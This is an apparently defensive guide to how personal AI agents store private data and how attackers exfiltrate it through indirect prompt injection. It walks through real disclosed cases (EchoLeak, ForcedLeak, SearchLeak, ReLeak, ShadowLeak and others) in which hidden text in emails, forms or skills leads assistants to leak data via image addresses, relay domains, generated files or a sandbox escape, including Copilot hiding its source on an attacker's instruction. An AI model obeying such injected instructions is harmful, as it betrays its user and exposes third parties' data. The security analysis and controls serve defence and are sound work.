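# Protecting the private data a personal AI agent holds from theft

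## Taking stock of what a personal agent holds

A personal agent is an AI assistant that acts for one user through tools and keeps information about that user between conversations. A tool is any function that the assistant's language model can call, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, adding a calendar entry or sending a message. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way for users who switch on the relevant features. OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers, does much the same through the user's chat apps and files.

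Personal AI agents are now consumer products. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks in Gemini, a Google feature that acts on the user's behalf, had become free in six countries. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that draws on connected apps and past chats and can run scheduled tasks while the user is offline and may be unable to stop a mistake.

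An agent's private context is everything about the user that it can read: memories, past conversations, files, connected accounts, and the credentials that open those accounts. Exfiltration means moving any of this data to a place where an attacker can read it. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, because text in an email or on a web page can lead the agent itself to send the data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists seventeen public demonstrations of such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the particular route the data had taken, but the underlying weakness remained. Anyone protecting such an agent therefore needs to know what it holds, who can put text in front of it, and how data can leave.

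### One request, step by step

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it should take into account has to be in its context window, the text that the surrounding software gives it for that call. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop of four stages. Suppose the user asks the agent to find an evening for dinner with a friend and to let the friend know.

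1. **Retrieval.** The software gathers the recent turns of the session and looks in the memory store, the place where the agent keeps information from one session to the next, for records related to the request. It might find that the friend is vegetarian and that the user keeps Tuesdays free.
2. **Planning.** The model receives one long text with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved memories, the session so far, descriptions of the available tools and the current input. Its output is either a tool call with parameters or a final answer.
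3. **Action.** The software runs the tool, here a calendar search, and the result becomes the input for the next round.
4. **Writing.** The software appends the input and the action to the session record. It may also write them to the long-term store, sometimes after summarising them.

The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit, which common agent frameworks set at 5 to 20 tool calls per request. By the end, the agent has accessed the memory store, the calendar and the mailbox to handle the user's one-sentence dinner request.

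From the second round of the loop onward, the retrieval step uses the tool's response as its search key. This matters for security because a web page or email that the agent has just read helps determine which private records enter the context window next.

### What accumulates, and who controls it

**Saved memories** are short statements about the user. ChatGPT saves details that the user asks it to remember and, where that behaviour is available, saves others unprompted, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude also does both, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that it saves individual topics during a chat. Gemini has a list that the user adds to in the settings or by asking in a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, OpenClaw writes preferences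 to one plain text file (USER.md) and lasting facts and decisions to another (MEMORY.md), and normally loads both at the start of a session. ChatGPT instead looks for relevant context when that seems likely to improve a response.

Users of all four products can read and delete saved memories, but deleting a memory or a chat may not remove all the information in it. ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so a user has to delete both to remove the information, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Deleting a conversation in Claude also leaves the memory entries that came from it.

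**Conversation history** is larger and less tidy. It contains text from the user, the model and every outside source that a tool brought into the chat. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that session transcripts can include pasted secrets, file contents and command output. ChatGPT can draw on past chats with no separate storage limit. Claude searches past chats on paid plans, and the user can see when this happens because the search appears in the chat as a tool call.

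Chat history can also contain data that an agent is barred from saving to memory. Anthropic bars Claude from saving government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even on request, and leaves out topics such as health and religion unless the user opts in. Those rules apply to saved memories, but a bank account number that the user once typed into a chat is presumably still in that chat, where a search could find it. Anthropic's incognito chats and OpenAI's temporary chats keep a conversation out of later personalisation, but the user has to remember to use them beforehand.

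**Summaries and inferred profiles** hold things the user may never have said, because a program writes them from everything else in the inventory. ChatGPT's newer memory continually updates a broad summary, and the version users see may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Google infers more. According to its *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Gemini draws insights about the user's relationships and the people in the user's life. Depending on settings, it also links the user's face in photos with locations and times to work out the user's interests and where they have been.

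Companies have had reasons to hide these profiles from users. According to Mikhail Parakhin, quoted by Willison, Microsoft planned to let users see and edit the profiles created by an early version of Bing's memory, but hid them after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Current products are more open, but correcting every line of a visible summary may not correct all the data behind it.

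**Files, mail and calendars** differ from the stores above because other people routinely write to them. Anyone with the address can put text in a mailbox. Gemini can connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Photos, YouTube, Search history and Google Wallet, which may include payment methods and information from linked financial accounts. It automatically gains access to data the user adds to these apps later. The agent reads such sources through tools when a request requires it, or to personalise an answer. Google says that to remove a piece of information, the user has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentions it, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in either place. Even then, a change in the connected app may take days to affect Gemini.

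**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the agent act as the user. In a hosted service, the company keeps the tokens, and the user's only control is to disconnect an app. OpenClaw keeps them on the user's disk. Its documentation lists WhatsApp credentials, bot tokens for chat services and login tokens for connected tools, and advises users to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets. The software can use a token without showing it to the model, but an agent that can read files or run commands under the same user account may be able to open the files where tokens are stored. For this reason, OpenClaw recommends tight file permissions and, on a shared machine, a separate account for the program.

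Copies are the last item and the easiest to overlook. OpenClaw's isolated workspaces for running tools can accumulate copies of the files that pass through them, and its logs may include web addresses and summaries of tool calls. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a command that removes the memories derived from a chosen session, but not the original transcript, untracked paraphrases, exports, outside backups or anything other agents have stored. According to the documentation, an empty result is "not a certificate that no related information remains". The same caution probably applies to the hosted assistants, whose users have less opportunity to check.

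### Four designs for a memory store

The Agentic AI Foundation's overview, *Agent memory*, defines agent memory as information or execution state that persists beyond one model call and that the agent can use later. *Trojan Hippo*, a security study by Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), compared four widely used designs that fit this definition. Most products combine these designs.

The simplest is **full history in a sliding window**. The software appends every message and tool result to a running record. With each request, it copies as much of the recent record as fits into the context window, leaving out the oldest part when the record is too long. Gao and colleagues describe a window that empties when a new session begins, whereas Piet and colleagues treat one that carries over between sessions as a form of long-term memory. The software doesn't have to select or write memories, and the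 model receives all the recent material, whether or not it is relevant to the request. For example, a question about train times can go to the model along with last night's conversation about a divorce.

**Retrieval from indexed chunks**, often called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, adds only selected chunks of past conversations and documents to the context window. The software splits the text into chunks, converts each chunk *d* into a list of numbers *e(d)* called an embedding, and stores the embeddings in an index. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a new input *x* arrives, the software computes *e(x)* and retrieves the *k* chunks whose embeddings are closest to it.

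Products adjust this ranking. In the default setup that OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes, the search multiplies relevance by an importance factor and by a recency factor that halves every 30 days, so a two-month-old note keeps a quarter of its weight. A small *k* limits how much private context one request exposes, but not what a series of requests can bring up. Taking inventory is also harder because such indexes, as Piet and colleagues note, typically give the user no interface for inspecting their contents.

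An **explicit list** of saved notes is much easier to audit, because the user can read it in the settings and delete entries. The model adds a sentence to the list by calling a tool, either when the user asks it to remember something or unprompted. The list stays short, but the software places all of it in the context window of every later conversation, including those in which the agent reads a stranger's web page. ChatGPT's first memory feature, which Willison examined in February 2024, worked this way.

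In the fourth design, **automatic fact extraction**, the agent saves facts without being asked. The best-known example is Mem0, a memory layer that developers add to their agents. After an exchange, a separate model call extracts short factual statements from the latest messages. The system looks up the stored facts most similar to each new one, and a model decides whether to add the new fact, revise an old one, delete one that it contradicts, or do nothing. The agent later retrieves facts by similarity, as in the indexed design. The resulting store is compact and current, which is useful to the user but also makes a page of facts about their income, health and family more valuable to a thief than the thousand messages it came from.

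The large assistants have moved towards this last design. In September 2025, Claude's memory for individual subscribers consisted of two search tools over raw past chats, and each conversation otherwise started with no memory of earlier ones. By August 2026, Claude was saving topics during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that ordinary chats now share this memory with Cowork, its product for delegating longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. OpenClaw mixes designs. It keeps daily notes in a searchable index, and a scheduled background process promotes some of that material into MEMORY.md, based partly on how often earlier searches returned it. Today's and yesterday's notes also load when the user starts over with a reset command.

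A personal agent remembers data in several ways within one product, so an auditor has to check separately what loads every time, what a search can reach, and what is only stored on disk.

### How outside text comes to direct the agent

Language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they do not reliably distinguish whose instructions those are. The system prompt, the user's request, the memories and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in that sequence enforces the priority of one source over another. In 2022, Willison named this weakness prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command.

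*Indirect* prompt injection is the form that concerns a personal agent. An attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, meaning text or images the agent reads that someone other than the user may have created, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Piet and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with the first systematic account. The attack does not always succeed, because models' output varies from run to run and developers can train or instruct models to ignore such text. These defenses lower the success rate, but Willison objects that an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways and needs only one that works.

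Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that holds authority on behalf of one party and is tricked by another into misusing it. The attacker has no access to the mailbox, but the user has given the agent access, so the mail server receives a properly authorised request when the agent reads or forwards a message. Passwords, encryption and access rights can all work as intended while an attacker steals the data. Piet and colleagues trace the confusion to a failure to separate the channel for the user's instructions from the channel for content the agent retrieves.

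How much such an attacker can do depends on their access. *Trojan Hippo* assumes an outsider who can only leave text where the agent will read it. They cannot alter the agent's code, its system prompt or the user's requests, or directly read or write the memory store. In the study's email setting, the attacker controls the sender name, subject and body of an incoming message, but cannot pose as the user or alter mail from real contacts in transit.

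Piet and colleagues assume that this outsider knows the system prompt, the type of memory store and the list of tools, but not the model's internal weights. They assume this much knowledge because a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker also holds against a weaker one, and because anyone can set up a similar agent and probe it at leisure. The attacker can confirm success only when data arrives. A failed attempt looks the same from outside whether the agent never read the message, ignored it or was blocked.

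A tool supplier has closer access to the data, because the agent sends it information in the parameters of each call. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who offers a tool through a public marketplace and can change what its server does after users have connected it. This attacker knows nothing in advance about the contents of the victim's memory and can't see prompts or logs. Even without an attack, a request to book a medical appointment may pass on a health condition from memory. Hosted services keep each user's memory separate from other users', but that doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent is sending its own user's data to the wrong recipient.

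A third position exists when several people can message the same agent. OpenClaw describes its software as a personal assistant with "one trusted operator boundary" and says it is not a barrier between users who distrust one another. If everyone in a workplace can message an agent that has access to sensitive files, any of them may be able to extract those files through its tools.

### The three conditions for theft

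Willison attributes the danger to a combination of three capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta. The agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content that an attacker could use to direct it, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data to the attacker. This kind of theft does not work if any one of the three is missing.

The third condition, an outbound channel, covers any action of the agent or its app that carries information to a third party. This includes sending mail and making any web request, since the address can contain data. An app makes such a request when it loads an image or a user clicks a link. Ordinary features can also be outbound channels. ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location or diet, to word a web search, and Gemini shares data from connected apps with other services when a task requires it.

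One tool can meet all three conditions by itself. Willison's example is the GitHub connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside tools into assistants. The connector could read public issue reports, which strangers can file, read private code repositories, and publish proposed changes. Users who combine tools from several sources can create the same risk without noticing, and then no single vendor can fix it.

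Almost every useful personal agent meets all three conditions, so the trifecta works poorly as a yes-or-no test for a whole product. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely, but an email assistant that did so would lose most of its purpose. The conditions are more useful when applied to each task and each tool. If an agent has a memory store, attackers can plant instructions in one session that take effect in another. The agent might read a stranger's text in March and access private data in June, and checking each session separately would miss the connection.

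Piet and colleagues say a defence must ensure that no sequence of content under the attacker's control can cause the agent to send the user's information anywhere without the user's consent. This demanding standard concerns only where information ends up and does not require the defence to detect bad text.

### A worked inventory

Ruth Hale, an invented user, is a self-employed bookkeeper. Her assistant can read and send mail, create calendar events with guests, edit notes and browse the web, and its memory is on. She shares one of her notebooks with a client. The table lists each data store. It also includes the web and the chat window because data can enter and leave through them.

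| Store or surface | Contents and sensitivity | Who can write to it | Outbound channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Very high: client invoices, bank notices, medical letters, password-reset messages | Anyone who has the address | Sending, replying, forwarding |
| Calendar | High: whereabouts, clinic visits, clients' names | Ruth, the agent, anyone who can send an invitation | Invitations and the event text that guests see |
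| Private notes | High: tax drafts, account numbers | Ruth, and the agent when it copies text in | None of their own |
| Shared notebook | Medium: one client's figures | Ruth, the agent, the client | Every edit, since the client can read it |
| Web pages | Low for public pages, high where Ruth is logged in | Site owners, commenters, advertisers | Page addresses, search terms, forms |
| Saved memories and profile | High: income, health and family in condensed form | Ruth, and the agent after reading any source | None of their own; details can enter searches and tool calls |
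| Conversation history | Very high: everything Ruth has discussed, plus tool results | Ruth, the agent, and indirectly the author of any text it read | None of its own |
| Credentials | Very high: they open the accounts above | Ruth, when she connects an app, and the service | None of their own, unless a tool can read them |
| Chat window | Shows parts of all the rest | The agent | Links and images in its replies |

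The sensitivity ratings are judgements, and Ruth might order them differently. The mailbox ranks highest because anyone who can read its password-reset messages can probably get into her other accounts, and because much of what it holds belongs to her clients, who never agreed to her using an assistant. The ratings also take into account whether the harm can be undone. Ruth can replace a stolen password in minutes, but she can't make a stolen medical history private again.

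The column of writers shows that very few of the stores contain only what she wrote. Strangers can write directly to the mailbox, the calendar and the web pages. Their words can also reach the memories, the history and even the private notes when the agent copies or summarises them. A label such as "my notes" therefore identifies the owner of a store that may still contain text from strangers.

Suppose Ruth now tries to remove one of the conditions. Switching off web access is not enough, because the mailbox alone supplies private data, untrusted text and a way to send. Making mail read-only blocks the widest route out, but data can still leave through calendar invitations and the shared notebook. If she also makes the calendar read-only, stops sharing the notebook and keeps the web switched off, the assistant can still read and summarise but can no longer act for her outside its own window.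 It can still put a link or an image into a reply, and when her app fetches the image, the address it requests can carry data out.

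## Stopping links and images from carrying data out

### How displaying an answer can leak

A model's reply reaches the app as text, usually formatted in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. For an image, the text contains only an address, so the app has to request the image from the server at that address to show it. Most apps do this as soon as the reply appears.

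A web address can carry data as well as a location. It has a path after the server's name and often a query string, the part after a question mark where a browser puts search terms or form entries. Whoever runs the server can read all of this in its log. Suppose a stranger's email leads Ruth Hale's assistant to end a summary with a picture whose address points to the stranger's server and includes a client's name and tax debt. When Ruth's app requests the picture, the server logs the address, whether or not it sends back an image. Ruth sees the summary, perhaps with a broken picture under it, and the assistant has not used any of its tools for sending.

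Images in the assistant's reply load automatically, so they suit zero-click attacks, which need no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Link previews also load without a click, because many chat and mail programs fetch a linked page to show its title and a thumbnail beside the link. The fetch comes from either the user's device or the company's servers. A link without a preview sends nothing until the user clicks it.

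That click offers limited protection, because users can't always see what a link contains. *Trust No AI* (2024), an overview of prompt injection attacks, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and offer a link that contained the results in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

Leaks through images go back to 2023. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes the first reported attack on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, after Google let it read personal documents. The attacker shared with the user a Google Doc that contained the instructions, and Bard sent the data out in an image address. Google allowed images only from its own domain, but anyone can use its Apps Script service to run a small program on that domain that receives data. Google said it had fixed the problem. Most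 later cases also involve a trusted domain with capabilities that the people who trusted it had not considered.

### EchoLeak: three filters and a relay

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions from the mail, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data with one email. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the researchers published the attack, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), on 11 June.

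Fortune (2025) called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, makes a narrower claim, which is easier to defend because Bard's images also loaded by themselves. Ravia writes that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious document or could take only very limited data. EchoLeak had neither limitation. The attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot then retrieved it together with internal material. The attack could send out anything in the context window, including the chat history and retrieved files.

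The email had to get past several safeguards. The first was a classifier, a separate model that screens incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier passed it. The second was a filter that removed external links from Copilot's replies before the user could click them. It recognised the most common Markdown notation for a link but missed others that the app also displayed as links. The attack now worked if the employee clicked the link.

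The same gap let an external image through the filter. Browsers load images automatically, so this should have removed the need for a click. But the browser blocked the image because the attacker's server was not listed in the **content security policy** of Microsoft's site. A website sends this list with its pages to specify which sources the browser may load images, scripts and other material from.

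The researchers therefore looked through the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, did not require this. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker with the data still in the address. Copilot also normally cites the documents it used for an answer, but the attacker had written in the email that its reader should not mention it, and Copilot complied.

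*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, reports that Microsoft afterwards removed the overlooked link notations and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft's patches also reportedly let customers keep outside mail away from Copilot in some contexts, though its answers then miss relevant messages. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

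The classifier and the link filter both checked text, which an attacker can rephrase or reformat until it passes. The content security policy blocked the direct request no matter how the model wrote it. It failed only because one permitted service forwarded requests to any server.

### Permitted domains that expired or stored data

ForcedLeak, which Sasi Levi and the security firm Noma reported in September 2025, relied on a domain that nobody owned any more. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, offers companies a public web form whose entries become sales leads. An attacker could hide instructions in the form. When an employee later asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, about that lead, the agent collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in the web address of an image.

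Salesforce had a content security policy to prevent this kind of leak. According to Willison, the policy still allowed a domain whose registration had lapsed, so the researchers registered it and received the data in their logs. Salesforce corrected its list of allowed domains and added Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from generating links to domains outside an approved set.

Superhuman is an email program with a built-in assistant. In January 2026, PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products for security flaws, showed that an attacker could steal much of an inbox's contents by sending one email. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail. The assistant then gathered text from dozens of other messages, some financial, legal or medical, and placed it in the address of an image on docs.google.com, a reputable domain.

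Superhuman's policy permitted that domain, which also hosts Google Forms. A Google Form can accept an entry through the address alone, so when the browser requested the "image", it submitted the emails to the attacker's form. Google's servers worked as designed, and no request went to a suspicious site. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

Three months later, the same route worked elsewhere. On 21 April 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI that its agent Codex, when connected to a user's mail, could submit emails to a stranger's Google Form when the user had only asked for help sorting the inbox. The emails included legal correspondence and security notifications. OpenAI has fixed this as well. This suggests that developers tend to fix their own lists after a report about their own product but learn little from reports about other products.

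### Messages to oneself, and a filter that ran too late

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a leak that began with a malicious skill. A skill is a file of instructions for carrying out a procedure, and Cowork loads skills automatically from the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage.

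Cowork could send emails and Teams messages to the user without asking for approval. Although these messages went only to the data's owner, they could still leak data through external images, which loaded when the user opened the message. OneDrive can also create download links that work without a login. If an image's address contained one of these links, loading the image gave the attacker the whole file. PromptArmor reports a high success rate for this attack with leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, so using a better model offered little protection.

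The approval rule covered who would receive the message but not what the recipient's mail program would do with it. PromptArmor has since published a guide to securing Cowork. It advises administrators to examine skills, incoming mail and Teams messages as possible sources of injected instructions before enabling the product widely.

SearchLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed a month later. The victim had to click a link to Copilot's own search page, on a real Microsoft domain. The click delivered the instructions to Copilot but played no part in carrying the data out. Varonis, the security firm that found the flaw, explains in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the search text in the link went straight to Copilot, which followed it as a command. The Next Web pointed out that tools that screen links for phishing were unlikely to flag a Microsoft address.

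Copilot then searched the mailbox and wrote the subject line of a message into an image address. A subject line is often all a thief needs, because many services put login codes there. The attack could also reach calendar entries and company files. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned the formatting in a reply into inert text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the reply. Copilot's replies appear on screen piece by piece as the model writes them, so the browser requested the image as soon as that piece appeared, before the safeguard ran.

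The content security policy should still have stopped the leak, but Microsoft's list of allowed sites included its search engine, Bing, whose image search fetches any image address it receives. Bing therefore forwarded the data, much as Teams had in EchoLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, assigned it CVE-2026-42824 and fixed it on its own servers before Varonis published its findings on 15 June 2026.

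The route through Bing could have been foreseen from the EchoLeak disclosure a year earlier, in which Ravia printed Microsoft's whole list of permitted image sources. The list had 29 distinct entries, and 11 of them were wildcards that admitted every subdomain of a domain. One of those domains was bing.com. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak evidently did not cover every other service on the list that could relay a request.

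### ReLeak: three more ways out of the same assistant

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, formerly the Aim team, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, all three began with an email that the victim never opened and that Copilot retrieved while working on an ordinary request. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the different way each attack sent the data out.

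**Images through Bing** (CVE-2026-124115). Copilot put confidential data in an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request to an outside server. This attack resembles the last stage of SearchLeak but doesn't need the initial click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, weeks after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June, so that fix must have left some path through Bing open. Microsoft fixed this flaw on 15 November.

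**Generated documents** (CVE-2026-124132). Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The researchers got it to save a file with confidential data embedded in a link. Nobody had to open the file, because OneDrive and SharePoint process new files in the background, and Microsoft's servers followed the link while doing so. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the disclosure, reports that in the researchers' tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. A content security policy on the chat page can't block this request, because the user's browser doesn't make it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 11 November.

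**The code interpreter** lets Copilot write and run small Python programs in an isolated sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, but the researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. This flaw (CVE-2026-78501) scored 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, up from an initial 7.4. Microsoft patched it before the other flaws, on 17 September.

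Cato knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft made all three fixes on its side, so users have nothing to install. The researchers used AI agents to draft test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Two of the three routes depended on abilities Copilot had gained since EchoLeak. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". That is harsh, given that Microsoft fixed every reported flaw, but the company was still closing these routes one by one after researchers had found them.

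### Controls, what they cost and how they fail

Willison thinks the outbound channel is generally the easiest of the three conditions for theft to remove. Five controls are available for displayed content, and each misses some leaks that the next can stop.

**The app shows no images from outside servers.** It can still display images that the user uploaded or that the company's own software made, as long as the model can't write their addresses. The user loses maps, product photos and charts from the web, which matters little for an assistant that mainly handles mail and appointments.

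This control fails when developers build it as a search for suspicious text. In EchoLeak, the filter missed other ways of writing the same image, and in SearchLeak, it ran after the image had loaded. It is safer to build the control into the component that turns text into a displayed page, which should have no means of loading an external image at any stage of a reply. The control also has to cover every place where the agent's output appears. In December 2025, PromptArmor reported a leak in Notion, a program for notes and documents, and advised stopping external images from loading without approval in both the pages the assistant writes and email drafts.

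With a **content security policy**, the browser checks each request against the site's list of allowed destinations and blocks any request that isn't covered. Neither the model nor an injected instruction can change the list, and the check works however a link is written. Developers have to maintain the list, adding an entry for every feature that loads something. Customers notice when an overly strict list breaks a feature, but an overly loose one causes no trouble until an attacker finds it. This probably explains why some lists have grown to 29 entries.

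The policy controls where the browser's own request may go. It does not limit what data the address contains or what the receiving server does next. It also covers only the web page it comes with. If the same reply is opened in a mail program, phone app or PDF reader, that program's rules apply instead, if it has any. A rule about images also does not stop a link from carrying data out when the user clicks it.

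**Allowlists.** An allowlist lists the only destinations or actions a system permits. Content security policies contain one, and so do link filters such as Salesforce's. Developers usually choose entries by who owns the domain, but the cases above show why this is a poor test. Microsoft owned both Teams and Bing, and Google owned the form service that received Superhuman's emails. A better test is whether an outsider can get data from the domain, either because a service there forwards requests or because it stores what people send to it.

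A domain is reasonably safe to put on the allowlist if it serves only fixed files that the company itself uploads and outsiders can't access its logs. Listing one exact host, or one folder on it, is better than using a wildcard. An entry this specific stops working whenever another team moves its files, so it helps to give each entry a named owner and a review date. Such a review would have caught Salesforce's expired domain.

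An **image proxy** is a server, run by the app's maker, that fetches outside pictures on the user's behalf. The policy then needs only one entry for images. The proxy also hides the user's network address from the outside site, which is why mail providers use proxies. But a proxy that fetches any web address it receives will still send out stolen data, as Teams and Bing did, because the data is in the web address. PromptArmor therefore warned Notion that the server that supplies its images must not redirect requests to other sites.

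A proxy helps here only if it refuses addresses that the model composed. For example, the software could record the exact image addresses in a page of search results before the model sees any private data, and have the proxy fetch only those. This requires servers and bandwidth, and some legitimate pictures will fail to load. The model can still leak a little data through its choice of which picture to show, but far less than the whole paragraphs it could put in an address it composed. If an attacker prepared *n* addresses in advance, one request reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 addresses.

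**Link checks.** An app can delete links to unlisted sites, display the full destination and ask before opening it, or show addresses as plain text. *Trust No AI* recounts that Amazon stopped rendering links in Q, its assistant for businesses, after a report of a leak. Users then have to copy an address by hand to check a source, which is tedious, so they may skip the check and miss the assistant's mistakes. Asking for confirmation is more convenient but protects less, because few people will read a long address closely and nobody can see invisible characters. An app should remove such characters before it displays the link. Link previews need the same restrictions as images, because loading a preview sends a request before the user has decided whether to open the link. An app can avoid this by limiting the preview to the site's name, which it can take from the address without fetching anything.

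None of the five controls affects the second and third ReLeak attacks. Scanning services, sandboxes and the agent's tools make their own requests, which need to be limited on the servers that send them.

### What to check, and which records show a leak

A reviewer can test whether images load automatically by putting a harmless picture on their own server. Using a test account, they ask the assistant to include the picture in a reply, an email to the user, a calendar entry and a generated document, then watch the server's log. A request from the user's device means that the app loads images automatically. A request from the vendor's network suggests a proxy, a preview service or a file scanner, and the reviewer should then find out whether it will fetch any address at all. ReLeak's documents took up to eight minutes to leak, so it is worth waiting at least ten. If no request arrives, that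 is encouraging but proves little about other ways of writing the image link, since EchoLeak got past a link filter by using a different notation.

The content security policy is open to inspection, because the site sends it to every visitor's browser. For each permitted image source, the reviewer should ask:

1. Does any service on this domain fetch an address that a user supplies? Varonis recommends treating every such domain as a possible way out.
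2. Can an outsider create a form, a page, a shared file or a program there?
3. Is the registration current, and does the company still use the domain?
4. Does the entry contain a wildcard, and would one exact host do instead?

The reviewer should also ask the vendor whether the app cleans each piece of a reply before showing it or only cleans the reply at the end, and which messages and files the agent can create without approval.

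After a disclosure, the useful question is whether anyone used the flaw before the fix. The table lists traces to look for.

| Way out | Where a trace may be | Suspicious entry |
|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | Saved conversation, browser log | An outside image address with long or encoded text, requested as the reply appears |
| Relay through a permitted service | Browser log, company web gateway | A request to Bing image search or a preview service that no user made, with a second address inside it |
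| Storage on a permitted service | Browser log, company web gateway | A form submission that loads as an image |
| Message to the user's own inbox | Sent mail, Teams history | A message from the agent with external images, or with a download link inside an image address |
| Generated document | File history, the vendor's server logs | A file nobody asked for, containing a link with encoded text |
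| Code interpreter | Record of executed code, the vendor's network logs | Any connection from the sandbox to the outside |
| Link that carries instructions in | Browser history, mail gateway | An assistant's search address with long text containing formatting code |

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* suggests that organisations that ran Copilot's enterprise search before the June fix look for unexplained Bing requests. A single request seldom proves theft, since people also use image search themselves. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), from a Brazilian site on digital forensics, recommends matching three records: the external email, the user's legitimate request to the assistant, and the outgoing request that followed. The assistant's record of which mailboxes and files it searched can then help investigators work out what the thief received.

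This evidence has gaps. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a company's network equipment records the server's name but not the rest of the address, unless the company decrypts traffic for inspection. Logs with full addresses also contain the stolen data, so they need protection too. If a permitted service such as Bing or Teams relayed the request, the customer's records show the connection to that service but not where the data went next. For ReLeak's generated documents, the customer's network may have no record of the transfer, because the request went directly from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's.

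## Limiting what tool calls can carry out

### How a tool's arguments carry data

An agent's tools can send data out even if its app never displays a link or an image. When the model calls a tool, it writes the tool's arguments, and the software passes them to whoever runs the tool. A page-fetching tool takes a web address, a search tool takes a query, and an upload tool takes a file and the account it should go to. A code tool takes a program, which may make further requests. The model writes all of these from its context window, which may hold both Ruth Hale's tax figures and a stranger's instructions.

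Permissions that separate reading from writing don't reliably show which tool calls can leak data. Fetching a page counts as reading because it changes nothing on the site, but the site's owner still receives the requested URL, which can contain private data. Similarly, a search sends its query to the search company. This is less dangerous than sending a request to the attacker's own server, unless the attacker supplies the search tool.

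Users rarely notice these requests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the titles and descriptions of web pages, which their test agent loaded automatically when a user asked for a summary. In 480 runs, the agent sent out private data about 89% of the time, and checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The 89% figure is weak evidence about current commercial assistants, because the agent used a small open model, the secret was placed directly in its context window, and the page text was not cleaned. The 95% figure probably applies to them better, because an agent can write a good summary and make a harmful request in the same run.

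### Which addresses an agent may open

In September 2025, the security firm Radware demonstrated an attack of this kind, called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT. It began with an email containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which the user had connected to Gmail, took sensitive information from the inbox and sent it to the attacker's server, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). As with ReLeak's generated documents, the request came from the provider's servers, so a content security policy could not block it and it would not appear in the victim's network logs.

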